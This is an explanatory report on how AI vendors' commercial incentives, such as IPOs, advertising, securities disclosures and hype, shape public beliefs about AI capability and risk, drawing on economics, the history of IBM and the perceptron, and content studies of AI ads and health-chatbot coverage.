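# How commercial incentives shape public understanding of AI capability and risk

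## What AI vendors say, to whom, and what they stand to gain

Companies that sell artificial intelligence (AI) supply much of what people know about it. They run many of the tests, publish the scores, and buy advertisements, and their executives give interviews and testify before legislatures. They attract buyers and investors when their products look powerful. Products that look safe also keep their users and give governments less reason to restrict them. Commercial incentives could therefore affect what the public believes about AI's abilities and dangers.

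A vendor is any company that makes or sells AI systems. The best known are the laboratories that build the largest models: OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). Many more firms add AI to accounting or scheduling software, or put their own brand on a laboratory's model and resell it. Gartner (2017), a technology advisory firm, already counted more than 1,000 vendors that said they used AI in their products. A reseller often has to rely on the laboratory's claims about how well the model works, and then adds promises of its own.

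### The products

A language model is a program that produces text. Its developers adjust its internal numbers until it predicts well what comes next in enormous quantities of writing, then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, uses "model" for this program and "system" for the whole product, including the chat window and any filters. The difference matters when reading a sales claim, because a test score often measures the model rather than the system the customer pays for.

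*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "AI agent" to mean an AI that makes plans toward a goal and works through many steps with little or no human oversight, for example by creating files, acting on websites or delegating work to other agents. A chatbot can list cheap flights to Lisbon, while an agent can also buy the ticket.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as a thousand exam questions with known answers, that testers use to score and compare AI systems. The result is a single number, which suits a slide or a headline. The number can be too high if the model trained on the benchmark's questions, a problem that Bengio and colleagues call data contamination. External validation guards against this by having people who did not build the product test it on data that its makers did not choose.

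A hallucination is a confident false output, such as the name, date and page number of a court ruling that no court issued. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release for the survey, reports that hallucinations have become less common. Performance remains uneven, or "jagged" in the survey's term. In February 2026 the survey found that leading systems could answer expert-level science questions but still had trouble counting the objects in a picture. This makes even an honest demonstration hard to interpret, because someone who watches a program solve a difficult physics problem will tend to assume, as they would of a person, that it can also count.

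### The size of the market

OpenAI said in July 2026 that it had more than 1 billion active users (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026). By early December, it said ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers (Faisal, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, 2026), or about one subscriber for every twelve weekly users.

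These are OpenAI's own counts. The 100 million paying users it reported in December aren't directly comparable with the 50 million it reported in February because, as Faisal notes, the February figure covered only individual subscribers and the December figure includes business plans. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item on the same announcement, reports that OpenAI also had more than 9 million paying business users in February. Including them, the total rose from roughly 59 million to 100 million, or about 70%. That is still very fast growth, but comparing the two reported figures directly would suggest that the total had doubled, even if both figures are accurate.

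Bengio and colleagues report that by February 2026 AI developers had announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's close reading of Anthropic's share prospectus, puts the company's commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion on hand. Future customers and investors have to supply the difference, and they will do so only if they expect a great deal from the product.

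Several of these companies have turned to the stock market. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, raised a record $75 billion in June 2026 after pitching itself to investors as an AI-focused space company. Anthropic broke that record in November by raising $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI filed confidentially for its own offering in June but did not set a date. *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes an analyst who thinks the company has few other ways to raise the capital it needs.

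Anthropic's first day of trading shows how much money can depend on expectations. The company sold its shares at $83, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion, up from $965 billion in May (Inquisitr, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range*, 2026). The next morning the shares opened at $111.50, and the company was briefly worth more than $2 trillion (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026). Part of such a jump is routine, since banks tend to price new shares low. Claude had not improved overnight, so the rest depends on what buyers believe about a technology that few of them can test.

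### Audiences and channels

Vendors talk to at least six audiences, and want something different from each.

| Audience | What the vendor wants from it | Usual channels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Customers: individuals, firms, public bodies | Sales and subscriptions | Advertisements, demonstrations, benchmark scores |
| Investors | Capital and a high share price | Securities filings, investor presentations, interviews |
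| The general public | Familiarity, trust, tolerance of new data centres | Interviews, blog posts, press coverage |
| Regulators and legislators | Rules the vendor can live with, sometimes rules that weigh more on its rivals | Testimony, replies to consultations, private meetings, system cards |
| Courts | Dismissal of a claim, or small damages | Legal briefs, expert evidence, sworn testimony |
| Possible recruits | Scarce researchers and engineers | Research papers, interviews, statements of mission, offers of shares |

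A system card is an AI laboratory's report on the tests, limits and risks of a model. Officials, journalists, rival laboratories and the security staff of large customers read system cards.

The law requires a company that sells shares to the public to make securities filings, which must include risk factors, or warnings about what could go wrong for investors. Anthropic's risk factors ran to 69,800 words, against 15,600 in Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". The pressure to be accurate comes from the lawsuits that follow false statements.

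Vendors face much more legal risk in some channels than in others. A false statement in a prospectus can cost a company a great deal, and lying to the US Congress is a crime. Consumer law forbids deceptive advertising. A chief executive's forecast in an interview carries far less legal risk, mostly because nobody can prove a forecast false when it is made. Securities law can also lead a vendor to say unusually little. When Anthropic (2026) announced in June that it had submitted a draft filing, it gave no price or number of shares and said the notice was not an offer to sell anything.

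The audiences overlap more than the table suggests. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that Anthropic's offering set aside up to 20% of the shares for ordinary investors. The same person may therefore hear an interview as a user, a voter and a shareholder. *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026) notes that Anthropic's employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day. That gives the people who write about a model's safety an interest in how the market receives it, though it does not show that anything they wrote is slanted.

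Vendors can also promise benefits and warn of risks in the same message. In a video Anthropic made for investors, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that if the company does this right "we can create an age of miracles", and that it must manage the technology's risks carefully, according to Inquisitr.

A vendor may also want things other than money. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, which are legally required to weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly, for the long-term benefit of humanity. When such a company warns about AI or praises it, it may be acting from conviction or from commercial interest, and readers cannot tell which from the words alone.

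### Ways in which a claim can mislead

Overclaiming means stating or implying that a product can do more than the evidence shows. For example, a vendor overclaims if it sells software that "detects lies" after testing it only on thirty students who were acting.

Downplaying a risk means describing it as smaller than the evidence shows, or leaving it out where it matters. For example, a company might omit from its medical chatbot's sign-up page the error rate that its own engineers measured.

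Hype is promotion that raises expectations beyond what anyone has demonstrated, whether or not any single statement is false. For example, a launch video that shows only the three best results from two hundred attempts will lead viewers to expect too much, even though all the footage is real.

Puffery is vague praise, such as "the world's most helpful assistant," that the law treats as opinion rather than as a checkable claim. A buyer can test a specific claim like "answers 95% of tax questions correctly," and the vendor may have to defend it in court.

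AI washing means exaggerating how much AI a product or company uses, or what that AI does. A start-up might, for example, sell an "automated assistant" whose replies are typed by contract workers. Axios' *The dangers of "AI washing"* (2019) described products labelled as AI that really ran on simple statistics or hidden people, and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan told IEEE Spectrum (2019) about firms whose "AI" was human labour.

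Gartner used the term "AI washing" in a press release of 18 July 2017, although many accounts credit it to the AI Now Institute, a research centre in New York, and wrongly date it to 2019. Gartner complained that vendors were applying the AI label "a little too indiscriminately" and compared this to greenwashing, or exaggerating a product's environmental benefits. BigDATAwire's *Now Trending* (2017) took up the phrase eight days later. The institute's web summary of its 2019 report, *AI Now 2019 Report* by Crawford, Dobbe and colleagues (2019), does not contain the term. Journalists in 2026 also use it in a different sense, for employers who blame layoffs on AI when the cause lies elsewhere.

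None of these definitions depends on the speaker's intent, but *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (2026) sorts cases of AI washing partly by whether the company meant to deceive. A court may need to know that. It matters less for public understanding, because an engineer who sincerely overrates her product misinforms buyers as much as one who knowingly exaggerates.

AI has improved so quickly that a vendor's claim that went well beyond the evidence two years ago may be true of today's products. It was still overclaiming when the vendor made it, because customers paid for something that did not exist. It is also fairly common for critics to make the reverse mistake and cite a failure from two years ago as if it were current, which leads readers to underestimate what AI can do now.

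### What "public understanding" can mean

People who worry that vendors distort public understanding may use the term to mean accurate beliefs about what AI can do, accurate beliefs about its risks, or attitudes such as trust and worry.

Beliefs about capability are the easiest to check in principle. If a patient thinks a chatbot reads X-rays as well as a radiologist does, someone can compare the two. In practice, the result depends on the model, the X-rays and the month of the test. Performance is also uneven across tasks, so success at one is weak evidence of success at another.

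Some beliefs about risk are also hard to check. Researchers can count how often a chatbot invents legal citations, but they have no record of past cases from which to calculate the chance that advanced AI escapes human control, and informed people disagree widely about it. A survey can show that the public's estimate of that chance differs from the experts' or a vendor's, but not that the public is wrong.

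Trust and worry can fit the facts well or badly, though they are not themselves true or false. For example, it makes sense to trust a navigation app and to double-check a chatbot on drug doses. A poll that finds more worry than last year doesn't show whether people have become better informed, because a person can grow more worried by learning something true or by believing something false. Someone can also know a lot about a product's faults and still trust it out of habit.

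Members of the public also differ in how much experience they have with AI. Bengio and colleagues report that over half the population uses AI in some countries, while in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably below 10%. People who use a chatbot every day can compare a vendor's claims with their own experience. Where few people have tried one, advertisements and news reports presumably have more influence.

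Vendors' incentive to mislead distorts public understanding only if their statements differ from the evidence, people come across and believe those statements, and their beliefs end up further from the truth than if the vendors had said nothing. These conditions may not hold, since some advertising just tells people about a product that works, and some buyers discount what sellers tell them. Any distortion could leave people with too much faith in AI or too much fear of it, or even lead them to underrate what it can do. The question is therefore whether vendors' incentives do distort public understanding, in which direction, and how anyone can know.

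## Why one company may both exaggerate and reassure

A company can profit from bold and cautious claims at the same time, depending on who is listening, whether they can check the claims, and what would happen if a claim proved false. Economists worked out most of this reasoning for cases such as car repairs and job applications, well before companies sold chatbots.

### Products that buyers cannot judge

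Dulleck and Kerschbamer, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, sort goods by when buyers learn what they are like. Drivers already know petrol, shoppers can inspect clothes before paying, and people learn about a wine by drinking it. With a credence good, buyers cannot readily judge the quality even after using it. If a mechanic tells a driver that her gearbox is beyond repair and fits a new one, and the car then runs well, she will never know whether a $40 seal would have fixed it. The term comes from Darby and Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). In a later paper, Karni traced this kind of fraud to sellers who both assess what the customer needs and supply it.

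Only some AI products are credence goods. People who read a transcript of their own meeting can tell whether the software got it right. But an employer that uses software to rank job applicants can't easily tell whether the ranking was any good, because it sees how the people it hired turned out but never learns how the rejected applicants would have done. A consultant who tells a firm that it needs an AI agent and then sells it one is in the mechanic's position.

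Business computers once had the same problem. *The Cosa Nostra of the Data Processing Industry* (Ensmenger, 2010) quotes a 1969 *Fortune* article on American firms that had bought or leased some 60,000 computers over fifteen years and were less and less sure the money had been well spent. In a 1968 survey, only half of corporate users were convinced their computers had paid off.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer ran an experiment in which 936 participants played buyers and sellers of a credence good. Making sellers liable for inadequate service improved the outcome a great deal. Letting buyers verify which service they had received helped little, as did letting sellers build a reputation. The experiment was a laboratory game for small sums, but it suggests that liability may do more than transparency to keep sellers honest.

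### Cheap talk, checkable disclosure and costly signals

Economists use "cheap talk" for statements that take no money or effort to make and that the listener cannot verify. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that such talk is informative only to the extent that the speaker and the listener want the same thing. If a vendor would say "our assistant is reliable" whether or not it was, the buyer learns nothing from the claim.

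Many people dislike lying, which deters them from making false claims. Streb and Torrens (2012), in *Honesty, lemons, and symbolic signals*, included this dislike in a market model and found that the presence of honest sellers makes trade more likely only if goods are traceable, which prevents arbitrage. Buyers of resold AI often can't tell who first made a claim, so the presence of honest sellers is less likely to help them.

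When buyers can check a company's claims, they can infer bad news from its silence, as Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981. Suppose five vendors have products with error rates of 1%, 3%, 5%, 7% and 9%, and each can publish an audited figure. Buyers assume that a silent vendor is average, at 5%, so the vendors at 1% and 3% publish. The average among the silent vendors is now 7%, so the vendor at 5% publishes too. That raises the average to 8%, and the vendor at 7% publishes. Only the vendor at 9% stays silent, and buyers can infer that its product has the highest error rate.

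This reasoning often fails in practice. Buyers may not know that a vendor has a figure, or may not see its silence as a bad sign. A vendor can also publish only the benchmark scores that make it look good.

A costly signal is a statement or act that is credible because it would be expensive for someone who did not mean it. Michael Spence introduced the idea in 1973, using education as a signal to employers. A refund guarantee works the same way. Suppose a vendor promises to return a customer's $10,000 if the software misses a stated accuracy. The guarantee costs about $500 a sale for an honest vendor whose product fails 5% of customers, and $6,000 for an exaggerating vendor whose product fails 60%. If buyers will pay $2,000 extra for the guarantee, only the honest vendor gains by offering it. A television advertisement may also be expensive, but it costs both vendors the same, so it doesn't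 show buyers which one is honest.

### Promises that attract money, and the people who believe them

A new technology needs money, staff and suppliers before it works, so its promoters have to attract them with promises. Researchers in the sociology of expectations, a field that Mads Borup, Nik Brown, Kornelia Konrad and Harro van Lente reviewed in 2006, treat these promises as causes of what happens next. Once a funder has accepted a promise, engineers have to try to meet it, and rivals join in for fear of being left behind. Moore's law, the forecast that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling, came true partly because chipmakers planned around it.

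The name "artificial intelligence" began as a brand, according to *Conjoined Twins*, a history column in *Communications of the ACM*. Researchers at a few elite institutions used it to tie their work to lofty goals and win research support. By the early 1970s, broken promises had made military and government funders reluctant to keep paying for some of the best-known projects.

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie found another source of confident claims when he studied nuclear missile guidance. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), he sketched how doubt varies with people's distance from the making of a technology, and called the curve the certainty trough. The engineers who built the guidance systems had doubts because they knew how many judgement calls lay behind the test results. Outsiders who opposed the missiles or were committed to a rival weapon also had doubts. People who managed or promoted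 the missiles, and relied on the engineers' figures, doubted least.

In the AI business, this middle group would include sales staff, resellers, consultants and the manager who championed the purchase. They do much of the talking to customers, and they can overclaim without lying. The *Fortune* article that Ensmenger quotes described firms that felt manufacturers, consultants and their own data-processing staff had oversold them on computers.

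MacKenzie's curve was a sketch, though, and does not fit every case. Myanna Lahsen, an anthropologist who studied climate modellers, argued in 2005 that people who build a model are sometimes too attached to it to see its faults.

### What exaggeration pays

An invented example shows how these incentives add up. A vendor has 1,000 prospects and earns a margin of $10,000 a year on each customer. If it describes its product honestly, 200 of them buy and all renew, so over two years it makes $4 million. If it exaggerates, 300 buy. It then makes $3 million in the first year and, if a share *r* of customers renew, $3 million × *r* in the second. It also runs a 5% chance of a $2 million penalty, which is an expected cost of $100,000. In millions of dollars, exaggeration is worth

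3 + 3*r* − 0.1

This is more than 4 when *r* is above 1.1/3, or about 37%, so the vendor can lose six in ten of its customers after a year and still come out ahead.

The penalty makes little difference. With no penalty, the threshold would be 33%, and doubling the chance of a penalty to 10% would raise it only to 40%. Whether customers notice the exaggeration matters much more. If the product is a credence good and everyone renews, exaggeration earns $5.9 million.

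The vendor's time horizon matters too. Over three years, with the same renewal rate each year, the threshold rises to about 63%. But a start-up that has to show growth to investors within a year would ignore renewals and compare $2.9 million with $2 million. The example leaves out disappointed customers warning others, which would favour honesty, and rivals exaggerating, which would make honesty more expensive.

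When a company writes a share prospectus, it can have a financial incentive to disclose risks rather than play them down. Under Section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue a company whose registration statement omits an important fact that it needed to include, without proving that the company meant to mislead them. Suppose a company is selling $1 billion of shares, and disclosing some danger would lower the price by 1%, or $10 million. If the danger has a 10% chance of occurring and would reduce the shares' value by $400 million, omitting it has an expected cost of up to $40 million. With damages covering the full loss, omission would be cheaper than disclosure only if the chance were below 2.5%.

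Warnings also protect companies legally, because US courts tend to dismiss lawsuits over a forecast if the document spelled out the danger that later came about. Companies therefore have reason to list every danger their lawyers can think of, so the great length of Anthropic's risk factors is a poor measure of how worried the company is.

### Predictions

If this theory is right, vendors would make their strongest claims where customers find them hardest to check. A vendor would be careful about the error rate of its transcription software, which customers will discover within a week, and bolder about "transforming" a firm's hiring. If the boldest claims were about tasks that customers check every day, that would count against the theory.

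Companies are also likely to say more about risks where the law penalizes omitting them. A company will probably describe dangers in its prospectus that it leaves out of its advertisements, even when both appear in the same month.

Commercial incentives should also lead vendors to discuss distant dangers more freely than present defects. A defect in a current product gives customers a reason not to buy it and plaintiffs a reason to sue. A warning about a catastrophe ten years away does neither, and may even make the product sound powerful. Whether vendors warn of catastrophe for that reason is a separate and disputed question.

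### IBM and the "giant brains"

A well-known story about IBM, which dominated the computer industry in the 1960s, seems to fit the theory. Parts of it hold up, but it gets the order of events wrong. According to the story, IBM sold its machines as "giant brains" in the 1950s, which frightened customers and led shareholders to complain, so by about 1960 the company was telling everyone that computers do only what people tell them to do.

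The story's best-known source is Pamela McCorduck's history *Machines Who Think* (1979). *Human Ambivalence Toward AI*, an article from NCCU in Taiwan, reprints the passage. IBM had let Alex Bernstein write a chess program for its 704 computer, hoping to show businesspeople that computers could solve problems as hard as theirs. Stockholders then challenged IBM's president, T. J. Watson, to explain why the company was wasting money on games. Sales executives also feared that customers would find the machines too threatening to buy, so they ran a hard-sell campaign that presented the computer as "nothing more than a quick moron".

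There is good evidence that IBM reassured the public. Ensmenger dates its efforts to the early 1950s. They included supplying machines, operators and training for *Desk Set*, a 1957 comedy in which Katharine Hepburn's librarians fear that a computer will take their jobs. In the film, a typing error makes the computer go haywire, and a bobby pin fixes it. Penn State's *Attack of the Giant Brains* reports that the historian Charles Yood found boxes of cartoons, articles and press releases about these fears in IBM's archives. Yood concluded that the industry had to run a full-scale public relations campaign, including testimony before Congress, against the idea that electronic brains would destroy jobs.

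The evidence that IBM started out by selling "giant brains" is much weaker. The phrase comes from the title of a 1949 book by Edmund Berkeley, a former insurance executive, and journalists took it up. IBM was reassuring people almost from the start. The Saturday Evening Post's *You're Not Very Smart After All* (1950) referred to "electronic monsters", but it also quoted IBM's president, Thomas J. Watson Sr., insisting that "no machine can take the place of the scientist". IBM didn't invent the slogan either. Science News' *Electronic Brains Must Be Told What to Think* (1949) had already made the same point.

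The evidence for the shareholders' complaint is largely people's recollections. In *This Could Be Important*, McCorduck (2019) calls the account that IBM feared frightening its customers "the usual story". She first heard it from Arthur Samuel, who wrote a checkers program at IBM, and in this version Watson Sr. was the one who worried. But Watson Sr. died in June 1956, before Bernstein's chess program was running, so any complaint about chess must have reached his son, Thomas Watson Jr.

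Accounts differ on how IBM's leadership viewed the checkers program. According to a 1997 book quoted in the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, Watson arranged a demonstration for shareholders and correctly predicted that IBM's stock would rise by fifteen points. According to the textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, Watson Sr. opposed the project to protect IBM's image. IBM may have welcomed the publicity in 1956 and regretted it two years later, but that is a guess.

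Readers also have reasons to be careful with McCorduck's framing. Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises*, points out that insiders wrote most histories of AI. Mirowski (2003), in *McCorduck's Machines Who Think after Twenty-Five Years*, went back to her interviews and found that the programmer J. C. Shaw had rejected the idea of AI as a science-fiction threat. McCorduck did not follow up on such comments. An author who expects AI to frighten people may be too quick to accept a story in which it frightened IBM's customers.

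Retellings have also exaggerated the story. IT Jungle (2014) says that orders for IBM's 701 computer dried up after researchers coined the term "artificial intelligence" for a 1956 conference. But in 1955, TIME's *The Brain Builders* had already described the 701 as an earlier model, and IBM had orders for 129 large computers, 109 of them for newer machines.

The better evidence shows IBM sending both messages at once, to different people. In that 1955 article, Watson Jr. offered businessmen "electric energy in the place of brain power". IBM saw no reason they could not mechanize more than 35% of their office work, up from 5% at the time. Watson Sr. responded to the fear that automation would put people out of work by telling TIME that every new source of power had made human labour more valuable.

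IBM's boasts were most accurate where anyone could check them. Wallace Eckert, chief architect of a large IBM calculator called the SSEC, said that it could compute the moon's position at six-hour intervals for the next century in under two years. That is about 146,000 positions. The Saturday Evening Post reported a speed of more than eight positions an hour, at which the calculation would take roughly two years.

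The industry's promises of office savings were much harder to check, and they did not hold up. According to Yood, by the late 1950s computers had clearly failed to deliver the rapid gains that salesmen had promised, and mostly did simple tasks such as payroll. The reassurance about jobs was closer to the truth. A 1961 government study found that 20 companies had laid off only nine of the 2,800 employees affected by a new computer, although Yood adds that some firms relied on women leaving when they married or became pregnant.

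IBM's behaviour doesn't fit the prediction about distant dangers, since the company worked hard to deny one, likely because its buyers felt personally threatened. Ensmenger found that resistance to computers came mostly from managers, whose work the new systems often changed the most. The prediction probably holds only for dangers that don't deter the buyer.

### The perceptron

In July 1958 the US Office of Naval Research showed reporters the perceptron, a simple neural network designed by Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory. Its connections changed when it made mistakes. In the demonstration, a program running on an IBM 704 learned to tell left from right after about fifty attempts. *The New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence".

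IBM's sales staff therefore described the computer as a quick moron, while the Navy described the same model as the ancestor of a conscious machine. The theory can explain this difference, because IBM needed orders from nervous managers, while the Navy and Rosenblatt needed money, colleagues and recruits, and had no customers they might frighten. Still, these two cases are weak evidence for a general rule, since historians remember them because they are striking.

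Support for the perceptron did not last long. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book about the limits of such networks, and *Conjoined Twins* refers to an analysis showing that researchers cited such work much less in the 1970s and 1980s. The Navy was overclaiming in 1958, but part of its claim came true more than half a century later, and much larger neural networks now talk, see and write.

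### Other explanations

Some people make bold claims because they believe them. In January 1956 Herbert Simon, a professor with nothing to sell to his class, told his students that he and Allen Newell had invented a thinking machine over Christmas. They had worked out a program on paper that proved theorems in logic. Simon was a builder, so his confidence also does not fit MacKenzie's curve. But sincerity and incentives can work together. If investors fund optimists and companies promote them, the people who speak for an industry will be optimistic without anyone having lied.

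Experts also honestly disagreed. Howard Aiken, who built computers at Harvard, told The Saturday Evening Post that they "can't think any more than a stone". Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, saw a startling likeness to the human brain. In another article, TIME described the two camps as radicals and conservatives, and reported that Aiken conceded the machines showed, at least in rudimentary form, every attribute of human thinking except imagination. Much of the quarrel was about what "thinking" means. In *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, published in *Fortune*, Burck (1964) wrote that a computer must be told what to do and how to do it, and that AI researchers disagreed "widely and acrimoniously" about their own goals. Informed people held the view in IBM's slogan without being paid to.

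Journalists had their own reasons to dramatize AI. Rosenblatt complained in 1962 that the press had covered the perceptron with the discretion of "a pack of happy bloodhounds", and cited an Oklahoma headline about a Frankenstein monster. Darrach (1970) rejected the "soothing conventional view" that the computer is a glorified abacus, and quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. Minsky later insisted he had been misquoted.

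Sceptics can add to the excitement too. *Imagining the Thinking Machine*, a study of AI's early years, argues that criticism helped AI win attention in scientific debate and among the public. A similar concern led to the recent term "criti-hype", which means criticism that accepts and spreads a vendor's claims about its product's power.

Each of these explanations would leave different evidence. Sincere enthusiasts should say much the same thing to everyone. If journalists supply the drama, it should appear in newspapers but not in a company's own documents. A speaker who responds to incentives should change the message to suit the audience. McCorduck recalls full-page IBM advertisements from about 1981 assuring the public that computers were big dumb machines that could never think. At the time, IBM's laboratories were working on speech recognition and robotics. She also learned that Ralph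 Gomory, IBM's senior vice-president for science and research, had called AI the wave of the future in a talk in about 1973.

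## What AI advertisements and press coverage say

Vendors control what their advertisements say, so exaggeration should be easiest to find there. In news reports and social media posts, other people can question a vendor's claims, repeat them or add their own enthusiasm. Researchers study this material through content analysis, sorting messages into defined categories and counting them.

### Fifty-three promotional videos

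In *Unveiling Hype Patterns in AI Advertising*, Zhu, Yao and Lupetti (2026) examined 53 promotional videos for 29 generative AI products, which make new text, images, video or code. The videos were released between August 2022 and July 2024. The researchers took them mainly from vendors' official YouTube channels, favoured those with many views, and left out tutorials and influencer endorsements.

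The researchers divided the videos into 248 units, labelled what each showed or claimed, and grouped the labels into six hype patterns. A video can fit several patterns.

| Hype pattern | Videos (of 53) | What the researchers counted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mystifying AI | 50 | Hiding how the product works, inflating its performance, leaving out risks, or presenting it as magic |
| Democratising AI | 23 | Promising that anyone can now do skilled work, or that AI will free workers from dull tasks |
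| Prophesying AI | 16 | Announcing a new era, or promoting unfinished features as breakthroughs |
| Anthropomorphising AI | 15 | Giving the product human traits, for example by calling it a companion or a muse |
| AI washing | 11 | Borrowing the fame of products like ChatGPT, making lopsided comparisons with products that lack AI, or offering AI as a cure for everything |
| Fearmongering | 8 | Suggesting that people who don't adopt AI will miss out or become obsolete |

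The category of mystifying AI covers so many tactics that almost every video advertisement fits it. One advertisement shows an impressive result without the typed prompt that produced it. Another calls its features "magic video" and "magic design". One vendor promises to make users "10x more efficient" and supports the claim with user numbers that viewers cannot verify. An advertisement for Windows shows the slogan "the best Windows ever" in bold type, with a tiny, pale disclaimer that the screens are simulated and features may vary. At least one vendor sped up footage of its product in use without telling viewers.

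Only 8 of the 53 videos mentioned safety or compliance with rules, and one of those stated in tiny print that the product was not for medical use. The researchers treat a missing risk statement as a form of mystification, and they attribute the high count of 50 partly to how rare such statements are. Some of those 50 videos may therefore have made no inflated claims and only left out the risks, as advertisements for most products do.

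Zhu and colleagues' count of 11 AI washing cases also relies on a broad use of the term. They counted, for example, a vendor that called its AI search better than ordinary search without comparing the accuracy of the two. They mention false claims that a product runs on AI, but only as something known from lawsuits.

These videos appeal to the fear of falling behind. None of the six patterns covers warnings that AI itself is dangerous, so if vendors use such warnings to sell, they probably do so outside product videos.

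Zhu and colleagues also counted four "responsible" patterns in the same videos: 18 videos explained the product clearly, 17 disclosed technical details, 17 showed signs of authenticity such as a realistic interface, and 11 focused on what the product does rather than on the AI. One vendor said that its model makes videos of up to 60 seconds, which customers can easily check. Four videos displayed output that the vendor described as unmodified, although the researchers had to rely on the vendors' word for this.

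Most of the videos mixed the two kinds of message. In one, a small humanoid robot helps office staff get through a deadline and win a promotion. The advertisement also goes through specific uses of the product and promises that the output is free of plagiarism, while acknowledging that the training data came from the internet.

The hype patterns changed little over the two years. But the 53 videos from that period come to about six per quarter, too few to reveal a modest trend, and the first author judged the trend from a chart. The sample also ends in July 2024, so it can't show whether vendors have become more or less careful since then.

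In Zhu and colleagues' study, the first author alone coded the first 20 videos, the team merged and revised the codes, and the first author then applied them to the rest. The team settled doubtful cases by discussion. The study reports no agreement statistic, which would show how often people working separately assign the same label. Without one, the counts of "puffery" and "enchantment" are much harder to trust, especially as the researchers say they took a critical stand from the start. The omission hardly affects counts of facts, such as whether a video mentions safety.

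The study also covered only English-language videos, mostly for Western products, and only products relevant to creative work. It excluded tools aimed at medicine and finance, where a missing warning could do more harm. This makes it a poor test of the prediction that vendors make their strongest claims where customers find them hardest to check. Designers can see at once whether a generated picture is good, and vendors still exaggerated, though often about "magic" and "infinite" creativity, which nobody can check. To test the prediction, someone would have to code advertisements for hiring or diagnostic software in the same way.

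The researchers also didn't try the products. Some of the "10x" users may really work faster, and some of the sober technical descriptions may be wrong. Counting messages can't show which claims are accurate or whether viewers believed what they saw. Measuring belief takes an experiment.

### Health chatbots on five channels

On health, at least, ordinary users mention risks less often than journalists do, so they may not correct vendors' optimism. In *AI as We Describe It*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 62,783 English-language items from December 2022 to December 2024 that mentioned both language models and health. They used a language model to discard irrelevant items, such as complaints about students "abusing" ChatGPT, which left 21,773: 12,054 Reddit posts, 3,559 YouTube videos, 3,272 TikTok videos, 2,254 news articles and 634 research press releases.

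The study has no separate category for company advertising. The closest is press releases, in which universities, medical centres and government agencies promote their own research. YouTube mixes talks and business material with videos by private individuals, while TikTok and Reddit mostly carry users' own posts.

A program scored the emotional tone of each item from its wording. News was roughly neutral, the most negative of any channel, while TikTok and YouTube were the most positive. The typical tone grew more positive over the two years. One video called chatbots "the doctors you can always trust".

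News articles and YouTube videos also covered risk the most. About 79% of news articles and 76% of YouTube videos mentioned risks to the quality of information, such as invented answers, compared with 57% of press releases. TikTok and Reddit users were less likely to mention risks of any kind. Therapy was among the uses they discussed most, appearing in 27% of TikTok videos and 31% of Reddit posts, but only 3% and 6% mentioned that chatbots might weaken human care.

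Length probably explains part of the gap. The median TikTok video had 228 words and the median YouTube video 3,228, and a longer video has many more chances to mention a risk at least once. Length does not explain all of it, since news articles were much shorter than YouTube videos but mentioned information risks about as often.

Few items explained how a language model produces its answers, even though that process is why it can state a falsehood so fluently. The explanation appeared in 31% of YouTube videos but in fewer than 3% of items on each of the other channels, including news.

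OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini assigned the risk labels, so they came from the model of a company with a commercial interest in how people talk about AI. Compared with human coding of 100 items, its risk labels had an F1 score of 0.74, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed and false labels. They also agreed well with a Google model's labels on 500 items. Zhou and colleagues advise readers to treat the labels as approximate, and the large differences between channels are safer to rely on than any single percentage.

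Users have no obvious commercial motive for not mentioning risk. They may be repeating what vendors say, or they may like the product and not think about its dangers. The counts are consistent with both explanations.

### How much of the news comes from the industry

*An Industry-Led Debate*, a 2018 study by Brennen and Nielsen, analysed eight months of AI coverage in six British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about industry products, announcements or initiatives. The Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* reports that a third of the articles relied on industry sources. In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Nielsen instead describes the 33% as industry's share of the individual sources, almost twice the share from universities. His description is more likely to be right because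 he co-authored the study.

In *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker had eleven trained coders read 1,588 articles published between November 2020 and November 2022 in eight newspapers in Switzerland, Germany, Britain and the United States. The coders recorded who put forward each interpretation of AI. Journalists put forward 63% of the interpretations, business people 13%, scientists 12% and politicians 3%. Excluding journalists, business people account for about 36% of the voices, close to the British figure.

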